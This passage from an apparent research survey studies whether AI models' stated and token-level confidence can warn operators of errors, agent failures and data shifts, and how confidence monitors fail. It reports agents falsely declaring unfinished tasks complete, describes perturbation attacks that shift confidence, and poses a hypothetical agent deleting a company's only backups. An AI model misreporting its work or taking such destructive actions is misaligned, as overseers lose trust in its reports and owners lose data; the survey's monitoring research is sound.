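Token probabilities and stated confidence are partly independent, so an operator might watch for differences between them, which requires no labels. The operator could send an answer to a person when its token score is high and its stated confidence is low, or set an alarm for changes in the average difference between the two signals.

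The first obstacle with single answers is that the two signals often disagree even without a shift. The 4.9% that Kumaran and colleagues measured corresponds to a correlation of 0.23. If both scores followed bell curves with that correlation, 43% of answers would be in the upper half on one signal and the lower half on the other, compared with 50% if the signals were unrelated. A rule that flagged every such answer would send nearly half of all answers to a person.

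Averages are steadier, and the video experiment gives a rough idea of what they might show. On nearly the same questions, mean stated confidence was 3.8 points below mean token confidence with 18 frames and 7.2 points below it with 6. The gap almost doubled while accuracy fell by only one to four points. But the fall in stated confidence accounted for 2.8 of the 3.4 points by which the gap widened, so an operator watching stated confidence alone would have seen most of the same change.

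The average difference is also easy to change by accident. In experiments by Kim and Kang, changing the prompt used for the token score shifted the average difference by 58 points, while the questions, answers and stated confidence stayed the same. An alarm based on disagreement between the two signals would have to keep that prompt fixed and score the same answer with both.

The most serious limit is that both signals can fail together. On the specialist medical questions, neither separated right answers from wrong ones, so comparing them is unlikely to do better. Garg and colleagues' comparison of two networks had a similar weakness, because networks that make the same mistake don't disagree.

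Ortiz and She and colleagues measured both signals on changed data, but they evaluated each signal separately and did not test the difference between them as an alarm. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested a combination of the two on ordinary data. When a model states "95", their method also uses the probabilities of the other digits it could have written, and averages over them. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630. Average AUROC over four tasks was 0.670, compared with 0.661 for plain stated confidence and 0.623 for the token probability of the answer. This is a small gain, and it was not measured under shift. A direct test would set a disagreement alarm and a stated-confidence alarm to the same false-alarm rate, then count the labeled errors each one catches after the data change.

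## Does falling confidence warn of failure while an agent is still working?

An agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing an action, such as a web search or a shell command, reading the result and choosing again, sometimes dozens of times. If its confidence fell early in a run that was going to fail, someone would have time to step in.

In this section, failure means an unfinished task or a wrong answer. It doesn't cover agents that do harm or competently pursue a wrong goal. Most of the studies use AUROC to measure whether runs with lower confidence are more likely to fail. They don't test whether calibration worsens before a failure.

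### Confidence during long research tasks

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on three sets of difficult questions. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, require persistent searching for obscure facts. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions in many subjects. The agents could search Google and read web pages, using up to 80 tool calls per run. Each model attempted every question eight times. At each step the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also computed four measures from its token probabilities.

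At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal had a mean above 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were still below 0.70. The table shows stated confidence, averaged over the three sets of questions.

| Model | Success rate | AUROC at 20% of the run | At 50% | At 70% | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
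| Qwen3.5-122B | 39% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

Using the same signals in more complex ways hardly helped. Taking the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the AUROC at the halfway point from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

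Suppose an operator has 1,000 runs and 620 of them will fail, which is the study's average failure rate. At the reported rates, an alarm for confidence below 80% at the halfway point would catch about 385 of the failures, but it would also go off for about 180 of the 380 successful runs. The same threshold at the end of a run would catch only about 285 failures, with about 15 false alarms. Raising it to 90% at the end would catch about 470 failures, with about 65 false alarms.

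### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster from the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. Its confidence fell to 60% when it switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize, and to 55% when it combined the two clues. It then opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 85%, 90% and 95%. An alarm for confidence below 60% would have interrupted the run just before the agent found the answer.

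Software that looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch of approach in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of BrowseComp-zh runs and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch in a run and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. Final confidence was 15 points higher than its average over the first 70% of the run in successful runs, and 6 points lower in failed ones.

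Harder questions might both cause more switching and make confidence less informative. To check this, the researchers grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp questions into easy, medium and hard by how many of the eight attempts succeeded. In all three groups, AUROC rose from between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch to between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it.

This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of switching. Five steps after its last switch, the agent is also five steps closer to the end and may already have found strong evidence for an answer. Nobody can know during a run which switch will be the last.

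Early confidence was a better guide to failure on coding tasks. On TerminalBench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks, the halfway AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. Li and colleagues suggest that early mistakes matter more in coding because the files an agent changes stay changed, whereas an agent can abandon a web search without lasting effects. Coding runs also had fewer switches than BrowseComp runs, averaging 2.1 against 8.5. But the number of switches can't be the whole explanation, because runs on Humanity's Last Exam averaged only 1.3 and early confidence was a poor guide there, as it was on BrowseComp.

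The wording of the confidence question is another possible cause. Under the main prompt, the agent estimated how likely its current step was to find relevant information, rather than how likely the run was to succeed. Under two other prompts, it estimated the chance that its current path would lead to the right answer, and the pattern was the same for the one model tested. Even these estimates don't quite measure the chance of success, because an agent that is about to change direction could correctly give its current path a low chance and still succeed.

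For the same reason, the study's calibration figures are hard to interpret. Overall, 31% of runs succeeded. Mean confidence was 77% halfway through (ECE 0.46) and 65% at the end (ECE 0.34). But a confidence of 77% that a search will turn up something relevant may be well calibrated even if most runs fail. An operator who read the confidence as the chance of success would still be badly misled, more so halfway through the run than at the end.

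### Intervening during a run or restarting it

Li and colleagues then compared two ways to act on confidence. In the first, the agent stops to reflect and replan whenever its confidence drops below 80% during a run. In the second, the agent always finishes its run, then starts over if its final confidence is below 90%, with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten runs in total. With two models and all three sets of questions, restarting gave higher accuracy than replanning for a similar number of steps.

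Besides the difference in timing, a restarted agent gets a fresh attempt and learns which answer to avoid, while a reflecting agent continues the same run. The only other agent in the comparison had no intervention, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from using confidence to choose which runs to repeat, and how much would have come from repeating runs at random.

A restart rule also can't catch failures that end with high confidence. At the 90% threshold, it missed about a quarter of all failures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines the related problem of agents reporting a task as finished when it isn't. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, these false reports made up 76% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion.

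Watching what an agent does may give an earlier warning than asking how confident it is. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues had a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs as they unfolded and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the second model predicted failure better than the agent's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.56. At the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

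### Coding agents lose confidence whether or not they succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a struggling agent loses confidence while a successful one keeps it. The study used 100 difficult software tasks and three leading models of the time. A separate copy of the agent's model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after the agent had produced a patch (a proposed change to the code).

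After seeing the finished patch, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73% of the time on average, but only 35% of its patches worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Other agent studies have found similar overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks.

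During the work, confidence did fall, as the table shows.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | ECE at 25% | ECE at 75% | AUROC at 25% | AUROC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

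Confidence fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 while AUROC stayed near chance, so the estimates became better calibrated but no better at identifying runs that would fail. Claude's average estimate fell so far that the model ended up underconfident. Stopping every run with an estimate below 50% at that point would have ended many Claude runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Gemini's AUROC improved, but only 22 of its runs succeeded, so the figure is imprecise.

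Asking the reviewing model to find faults before it gave an estimate reduced its overconfidence. For one patch that failed, an ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line fix and gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Across all tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

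For GPT, this was only a general drop in confidence. Its estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed, and a simple recalibration of the ordinary estimates gave a much lower ECE. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points for failed patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. A useful warning needs a larger drop for failed patches, but with only 100 tasks, neither model's difference was statistically significant.

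Even before starting a task, agents lower their confidence too little when the task is harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, from the description alone, their chance of completing command-line tasks. All were overconfident, by 13 to 38 points on an easier benchmark and 15 to 41 on a harder one. Every model lowered its estimate for the harder benchmark, but by less than its success rate fell. Overconfidence therefore grew by two or three points, much less than it varied between models.

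### Does calibration get worse from step to step?

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tracked calibration during runs by asking agents at each step to estimate the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared the average estimate with the success rate of the runs that reached that step. Their tasks included HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Most HotpotQA runs took about three steps, while ALFWorld runs had a limit of 50. The table shows the overconfidence gap near the beginning and end of the step range.

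| Task and model | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 points | +29 points |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 points | +61 points |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 points | +42 points |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 points | +83 points |

All four agents became more overconfident at later steps, although the late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 estimates. An average over all steps can hide this change, because early underconfidence cancels late overconfidence.

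Part of the change comes from which runs are still going. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that half of 100 runs succeed, all of them before step 30, and the agent always reports a 60% chance of success. The gap between its confidence and the success rate is 10 points at the start. After step 30 only failures remain, so the gap is 60 points, although the agent's confidence never changed. This effect may also help explain why Li and colleagues found less overconfidence at the end of runs, since they compared runs at the same fraction of their length, which kept successful runs in the average. But Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence on HotpotQA even when they grouped steps by fraction, so this isn't the full explanation.

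An operator can't measure this gap for a single unfinished run, but can count the steps taken so far. On ALFWorld, a simple model given only the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for stated confidence. Llama's confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed, so taking it at face value would be misleading. On HotpotQA with Gemini, stated confidence did better than the step number, which was uninformative because the runs were so short.

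In ALFWorld, the researchers could also find each run's first error, because a built-in planner could calculate whether a step had moved the agent further from its goal. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. The agents' average confidence in that action was 86% for Qwen and 84% for Llama. In about six runs out of ten, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error. Yet no more than one in ten of the runs with an error succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps used up in recovering. A warning at the first error would have been early enough to help, but the agents' confidence did not provide one.

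### Is the task hard, or is this run going wrong?

A signal can have an AUROC above 0.5 because it separates hard tasks from easy ones, even if it can't detect a run going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every run of the second 90%, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. But its AUROC for telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task is exactly 0.5, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score.

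The researchers separated the two abilities by comparing successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. They tested predictors based on agents' behavior, published monitoring systems, and the internal activity of two models. Early in a run, the within-task AUROC was mostly 0.50 to 0.55, though in one collection it rose to about 0.60 by the tenth turn. Failures were also harder to predict for more capable agents. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest.

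These predictors did not use stated confidence, but the same distinction applies to it. The halfway AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 on TerminalBench was calculated across runs of different tasks, so it could reflect an agent's sense of which tasks are hard. The mid-run figures from Li and colleagues and Kaddour and colleagues may also be slightly too favorable, because an operator can't know that a run is half finished until it ends. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a published monitor and found an AUROC of 0.63 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of information. Most of the difference came from knowing how long the run would last.

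### Training an agent to predict its own failure

The most encouraging results come from *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), which trained the confidence signal instead of using it as is. The method extends RLCR, described earlier, from single answers to whole runs. It compares the confidence the agent stated at each step with the run's final outcome and applies the same Brier penalty.

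Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded runs from three simulated environments. Training raised the AUROC of the model's step confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld, a text adventure game, and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop, an online store. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better in the first two environments, with AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After controlling for those two factors, trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so the model had learned something beyond step number and output length.

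In a separate experiment, the agent trained while acting in ALFWorld, and its ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that most runs fail. Failed runs also last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs. The agent's mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that reported 5.7% at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were hardly better, at 0.044 to 0.054.

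Training also improved ranking, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% led to success before training and between 56% and 66% did after. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, however, training on ALFWorld brought no detectable improvement. The agent had learned to recognize sooner which tasks it would fail. On TextWorld, it also got better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task during the first few steps. This is the best sign so far that training could produce a real mid-run warning, though it comes from a single training run.

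These results don't contradict the weak early signal that Li and colleagues found. Their agents had no training in predicting outcomes and were answering research questions, where a poor start is easy to abandon. Hathidara's agent was trained on the kind of task it was tested on, and most of its improvement was in predicting which tasks it would complete rather than which attempts at the same task would succeed.

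Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, also report large gains, but from finished runs. They compute 48 features from the token probabilities of the entire run, such as how confidence changes between steps and how much it varies within one, and fit a simple model that predicts success. On GPQA's difficult science questions, the model's ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.45 for stated confidence, and its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.59. Features from the first and last steps were most often the strongest. Developers could use the method to choose which finished runs to repeat, but the results don't show that it would work partway through a run.

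Its calibration also got worse with some changes of task. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the model on Humanity's Last Exam, its ECE there was 0.03. When they fitted it on another set of exam questions, its ECE on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.50. The AUROC was about 0.64 both times. A monitor calibrated on one kind of task could therefore be far too optimistic on another while ranking runs no worse than before. Fitting on seven different datasets helped, and ECE was 0.12 on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that was not among the seven.

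### How good would a mid-run warning have to be?

Stopping runs early helps only if the warning is right often enough, because every false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated the necessary accuracy by replaying recorded runs of software tasks under a fixed token budget. A simulated monitor could stop a run after five turns, freeing the remaining tokens for other attempts. They compared this with a system that never stopped a run but chose its next task based on the expected chance of success and the number of tokens required.

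With a budget of 10 million tokens, the monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 before it increased the number of tasks solved. With 5 million, it needed about 0.93. A real monitor made no significant difference. The required AUROC would be lower if a false alarm were less disruptive, for example if it only led a person to glance at the run. It would also be lower if a failed run could do damage as well as waste tokens.

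Choosing tasks well helped much more. With 2 million tokens, a system that used another model's success rates to estimate difficulty solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for one that tried each task in turn. When there are no earlier runs to learn from, an agent's confidence before it starts could be used to estimate difficulty instead. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. Each was slightly higher than the same model's AUROC after it had seen the finished patch, but the differences could be due to chance.

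## When is a model wrong without any drop in confidence?

A confidence alarm misses an error if the model is as sure of its wrong answer as of its right ones. An audit that compares confidence with the correct answers may find the problem later, but only if there are enough errors of this kind to show up in an average. (A system that confidently pursues a wrong goal is a separate problem, because its answers may all be correct.)

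### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes a classifier of this kind almost certain of some answer.

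1. Each unit is either on or off. As long as the same units are on, the network's scores are a linear formula of the input plus a constant. The possible inputs therefore divide into a finite number of regions, each with its own formula.
2. Multiplying an input by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there.
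3. In that last region, the score of each class $k$ is $s_k\alpha + b_k$. Unless classes tie for the steepest slope, one class pulls further and further ahead of the others.
4. Confidence depends only on the differences between scores. If class $k$ has the steepest slope, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(s_k - s_l)\alpha + (b_l - b_k)}},$$

which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

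For example, if there are two classes and the leading one's logit is higher by $0.5\alpha$, its confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. With a temperature of 2.5, the network reaches 99.3% at $\alpha = 25$ instead of 10.

The same argument applies if a single measurement grows while the rest of the input stays fixed. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one measurement by factors of up to 10,000, most of the hospital models they tested became more confident, perhaps for this reason. Such scaling errors happen in practice, for example when a clerk enters a weight in grams instead of kilograms and so multiplies it by 1,000.

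Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real images and on noise. In the table, the unfamiliar images are letters for the network trained on digits, everyday photographs for the one trained on house numbers, and house numbers for the other two. A search algorithm adjusted the altered noise to make the network as confident as possible. The last column gives the median factor by which they had to multiply a noise image for the network to reach 99.9% confidence.

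| Training images | Mean confidence: familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Noise | Altered noise | Factor for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 9.9 |

Multiplying an image usually pushes its pixel values outside the valid range. But even when Hein and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the networks' confidence was still above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

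On unfamiliar but real images, average confidence fell for all four networks. An operator who watched the average would have noticed the drop, but an alarm on each answer would have done much worse. For the CIFAR-10 network, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs also accepts 78% of house numbers. All of those answers are wrong, because the network can only choose among categories such as "ship" and "frog". An audit would find this immediately if house numbers were common, since the network's mean confidence on them is 0.80 and its accuracy is zero.

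### When networks become cautious instead

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. The finding challenges the common view that networks are erratic and overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

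For a classifier trained in the usual way, the best constant prediction is how common each class was in the training data. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each, so confidence falls sharply. But if 90% of the patients in a hospital's records survived, the constant prediction is a 90% chance of survival. A model that drifts to this prediction for new patients will still look confident, and a confidence threshold of 0.85 would never flag them, however unusual they are.

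The two results are compatible. The theorem describes what must eventually happen as an input grows without limit, while the drift is a tendency that researchers observed on unfamiliar data. The CIFAR-10 network showed both. It was less confident about house numbers than about its usual photographs, but its confidence reached 99.9% on noise that was scaled up enough. In practice, the theorem matters less for photographs from a working camera than for laboratory values, sums of money and sensor readings, which can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

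Hein and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on the kind of photographs it was trained to classify. But its mean confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like its training data. Its confidence also reached 0.999 on noise whose pixel values were multiplied by a median factor of 45.

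Earlier work concluded that only a change to the network's design could entirely prevent arbitrarily high confidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding an extra class works, because that class outweighs the original ones as the input moves far from that data. The guarantee covers only far-away inputs, so it does not prevent confident mistakes on ordinary ones.

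### Language models that know the answer and get it wrong

Language models can make confident mistakes on questions they normally answer correctly. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, isolated such cases in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each model a plain trivia question six times, after three solved examples, and counted the answer as known only if the model got it right every time. They then asked the same question after a different introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. Another describes two students preparing for a test and contains a few spelling mistakes.

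When the model now gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the answer's first token
- the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's
- semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers all mean the same thing.

An answer counted as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. For example, the instruction-tuned Llama had answered that concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, but after the child's introduction it answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98.

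Because the new introductions could seem designed to cause mistakes, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) added more ordinary prompts in *HACK*, including instructions to be accurate. Across all the prompts, the three pretrained models they tested got 3% to 14% of the questions whose answers they knew wrong. Asking for truthful answers didn't prevent these errors. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

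The researchers also tested whether the models had the knowledge by shifting their internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% on questions that the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the distinction between errors made despite having the knowledge and errors made for lack of it, although most errors on known questions remained.

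Under ordinary prompts, 9% to 43% of errors on known questions were certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Certain errors were a much smaller share of all answers. For example, Mistral-7B got about 5% of known questions wrong on TriviaQA and 9% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. By the first-token measure, 18% of those errors were certain on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions, so certain errors made up roughly 1% and 4% of its answers to known questions.

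### How certain is "certain"?

The threshold for certainty was often low. For pretrained Mistral it was about 0.5, and three published examples of certain errors, all from pretrained models, had probabilities between 0.31 and 0.49. An operator who sent every answer below 0.9 to a person would have caught those three errors. Instruction-tuned models are more worrying, because about a fifth of instruction-tuned Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.9, while about a fifth of the pretrained version's had at least 0.5. Larger size didn't help, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one.

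Some of the reported errors may be correct answers, including two of the six examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, Gemma changed its answer from June Lockhart to Molly Parker, who played her in the 2018 remake. It also changed "biodiversity" to "species richness" as the measure of how many species live in an area, and "species richness" is the better answer. Such mislabeling may be less common than these examples suggest. In the later study, Simhi and colleagues checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct.

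An alarm set at the study's threshold will, by definition, miss every error that the study counts as certain. A stricter threshold would catch some of them, but it would also flag many correct answers, because the models often showed low certainty on those too.

A model that makes confident errors might still pass a calibration audit. On TriviaQA, the instruction-tuned Mistral gave 1,338 wrong answers and 16,512 right ones to known questions after the child's introduction. About 270 of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. If half of the right answers did too, accuracy in that high-probability group would be about 97%, and the group would be perfectly calibrated if its mean confidence were also 97%. A confident error is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has lost calibration.

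### Why repeated sampling misses these errors

In the first study, Simhi and colleagues tested three ways to withhold uncertain answers. One used the first-token probability, one used predictive entropy (how unlikely the sampled answers were on average), and one used the number of different answers in ten samples. All three failed to withhold a substantial share of the errors, and counting different answers performed worst.

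Suppose the model gives the wrong answer "hydrogen gas" 98% of the time. The chance that ten samples all agree is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%. The chance is the same for a question the model answers correctly 98% of the time. Taking 100 samples would measure the 98% more precisely but would not show whether the answer is right.

Rewording the question is more promising than repeating it. Each of these models had answered the plain question correctly, so asking it too would have exposed the contradiction. An operator wouldn't know which answer was right, but would know to check. Rewording won't work as well when the model makes the same mistake under many wordings, and high-certainty errors are unusually persistent. On Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors under any two ordinary prompts overlapped by 26% to 41% on average, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size.

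A second model might also help detect these errors. In *HACK*, two models' errors on questions they both knew overlapped by only 9% to 16%, so one model would often be right where the other was wrong. *HACK* doesn't test whether a second model can be used to detect errors.

The paper tests several other methods specifically on confident errors, meaning those the model makes with high certainty. Methods based on certainty worked well on errors in general but much worse on these. This is partly because of how the researchers chose the errors, but the tests used somewhat different measures of certainty, so the measures seem to miss the same errors. Prompts that asked the model to reconsider did worst. The most reliable method was a probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of error in the model's internal activity. Training the probe on more examples of confident errors improved on existing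 methods by 1% to 5%, though it still missed many errors. A probe also needs labeled mistakes from the same model, which an operator may not have for a new kind of input.

### When someone tampers with the question

Unlike the studies of known questions, *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested how a model's stated confidence changes when someone tries to deceive it. Obadinma and Zhu made small changes to questions or instructions, such as typos and synonyms, and searched for those that lowered the model's confidence. They mainly used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old.

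Changing the wording of questions affected the models' answers more than their confidence. Substituting, swapping or removing words lowered mean stated confidence by 7.6 points, but the models changed their answer on 42% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. Synonyms chosen to lower confidence reduced it by 5.8 points and changed 22% of the correct answers. The newer GPT-4o was steadier, but 13% to 25% of its correct answers changed while its mean confidence fell by only 5 to 7 points. Adding a phrase to the general instructions had the largest effect on confidence, lowering Llama's mean by up to 30 points.

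These attacks were designed to lower confidence, so they probably overstate how much warning an operator would get from other kinds of attack. For comparison, Obadinma and Zhu used existing film reviews that had been altered only to cause mistakes. Accuracy fell, but confidence fell by at most 5%. In another test, they removed words from questions, starting with the most important. The answers changed more and more often, but average confidence changed by less than 15% even with most of the question gone. An alarm based on the confidence of each answer would miss many of these errors, although the biggest drops in confidence tended to occur where the answer changed.

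Confidence can also rise for no good reason. When the user said in the question that they were 100% confident, GPT-3.5's mean stated confidence rose from about 69% to 97% under one prompting method. Obadinma and Zhu didn't develop attacks that raise confidence. They expect such attacks to have less room to increase it, because the models are usually very confident already.

Token probabilities offered little protection. Obadinma and Zhu checked them only for Llama-3-8B, where the correlation between stated confidence and token probability ranged from −0.52 to 0.31 before any attack and was mostly close to zero. On one set of questions, an attack that used typos lowered mean stated confidence from 43% to 20% while mean token confidence rose from 92% to 96%. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that attacks make the two signals agree even less, but the correlation fell in only seven of twelve comparisons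 and rose in the other five. The correlation was also unstable before any attack, ranging from −0.15 to 0.31 across four tests on the medical questions.

Labels would reveal the lower accuracy, but ECE might not. After the attacks, the ECE of Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o rose in some tests and fell in others. In one test, Llama-3-70B's ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.19 because the attack made the model less overconfident. Someone who tracked only ECE would have mistaken that attack for an improvement.

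### A rare cluster of errors disappears in the average

Even when confident errors do worsen calibration, an audit can overlook them. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated except on 1% of inputs, where it is always wrong at confidence 0.99. These errors add only

$$0.01 \times |0 - 0.99| \approx 0.01$$

to its ECE. That is easy to miss, since chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.02 on 2,000 labels.

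The effect can be smaller still, because ECE groups the errors with other answers of similar confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have a confidence of 0.99, and ten of those are the errors. If the other 590 are right 99% of the time, the errors add the full 0.01 to ECE. If the other 590 are all right, their confidence is slightly too low, which offsets part of the errors' effect, and the group adds only 0.004.

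The signed gap is less noisy, but the earlier test, which needed 340 labels to detect a change of 5 points, would need about 8,500 to detect a change of 1 point. If the model gives 10,000 answers a day and labels take a month to arrive, it makes about 3,000 of these errors before the first label comes in.

An operator can do better by checking the most confident answers separately. If a fifth of all answers have a confidence of 0.99, including all the errors in the cluster, then the cluster makes up 5% of that group. A sample of 200 answers from the group would contain about 12 errors, compared with two for a calibrated model. This works less well after post-training that pushes nearly every answer towards full confidence. If all answers have a confidence of 0.99, the same 200 labels would contain about four errors instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

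Sorting answers by kind of input is even more effective, if the cluster of errors falls within one kind. Twenty labels from a single hospital ward or product line would be enough to show that the model is always wrong there, but someone first has to suspect a problem in that ward or line.

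## Does calibration reveal wrong goals or harmful dispositions?

A system can be well calibrated and still do the wrong thing. Suppose a software agent has to free up disk space and is about to delete a company's only backups. It estimates a 99% chance that this will free enough space. If such estimates are right 99% of the time over a thousand similar decisions, the agent is perfectly calibrated on them. A calibration audit would check whether the deletion freed enough space, but not whether the company wanted to keep its backups.

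An idealized planner shows where the problem lies. It picks the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,R'(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the forecast probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, and $R'(o)$ is the value the planner gives that outcome. Calibration is a test of $P$. If $R'$ differs from what people want, accurate forecasts only make the planner better at producing outcomes they don't want.

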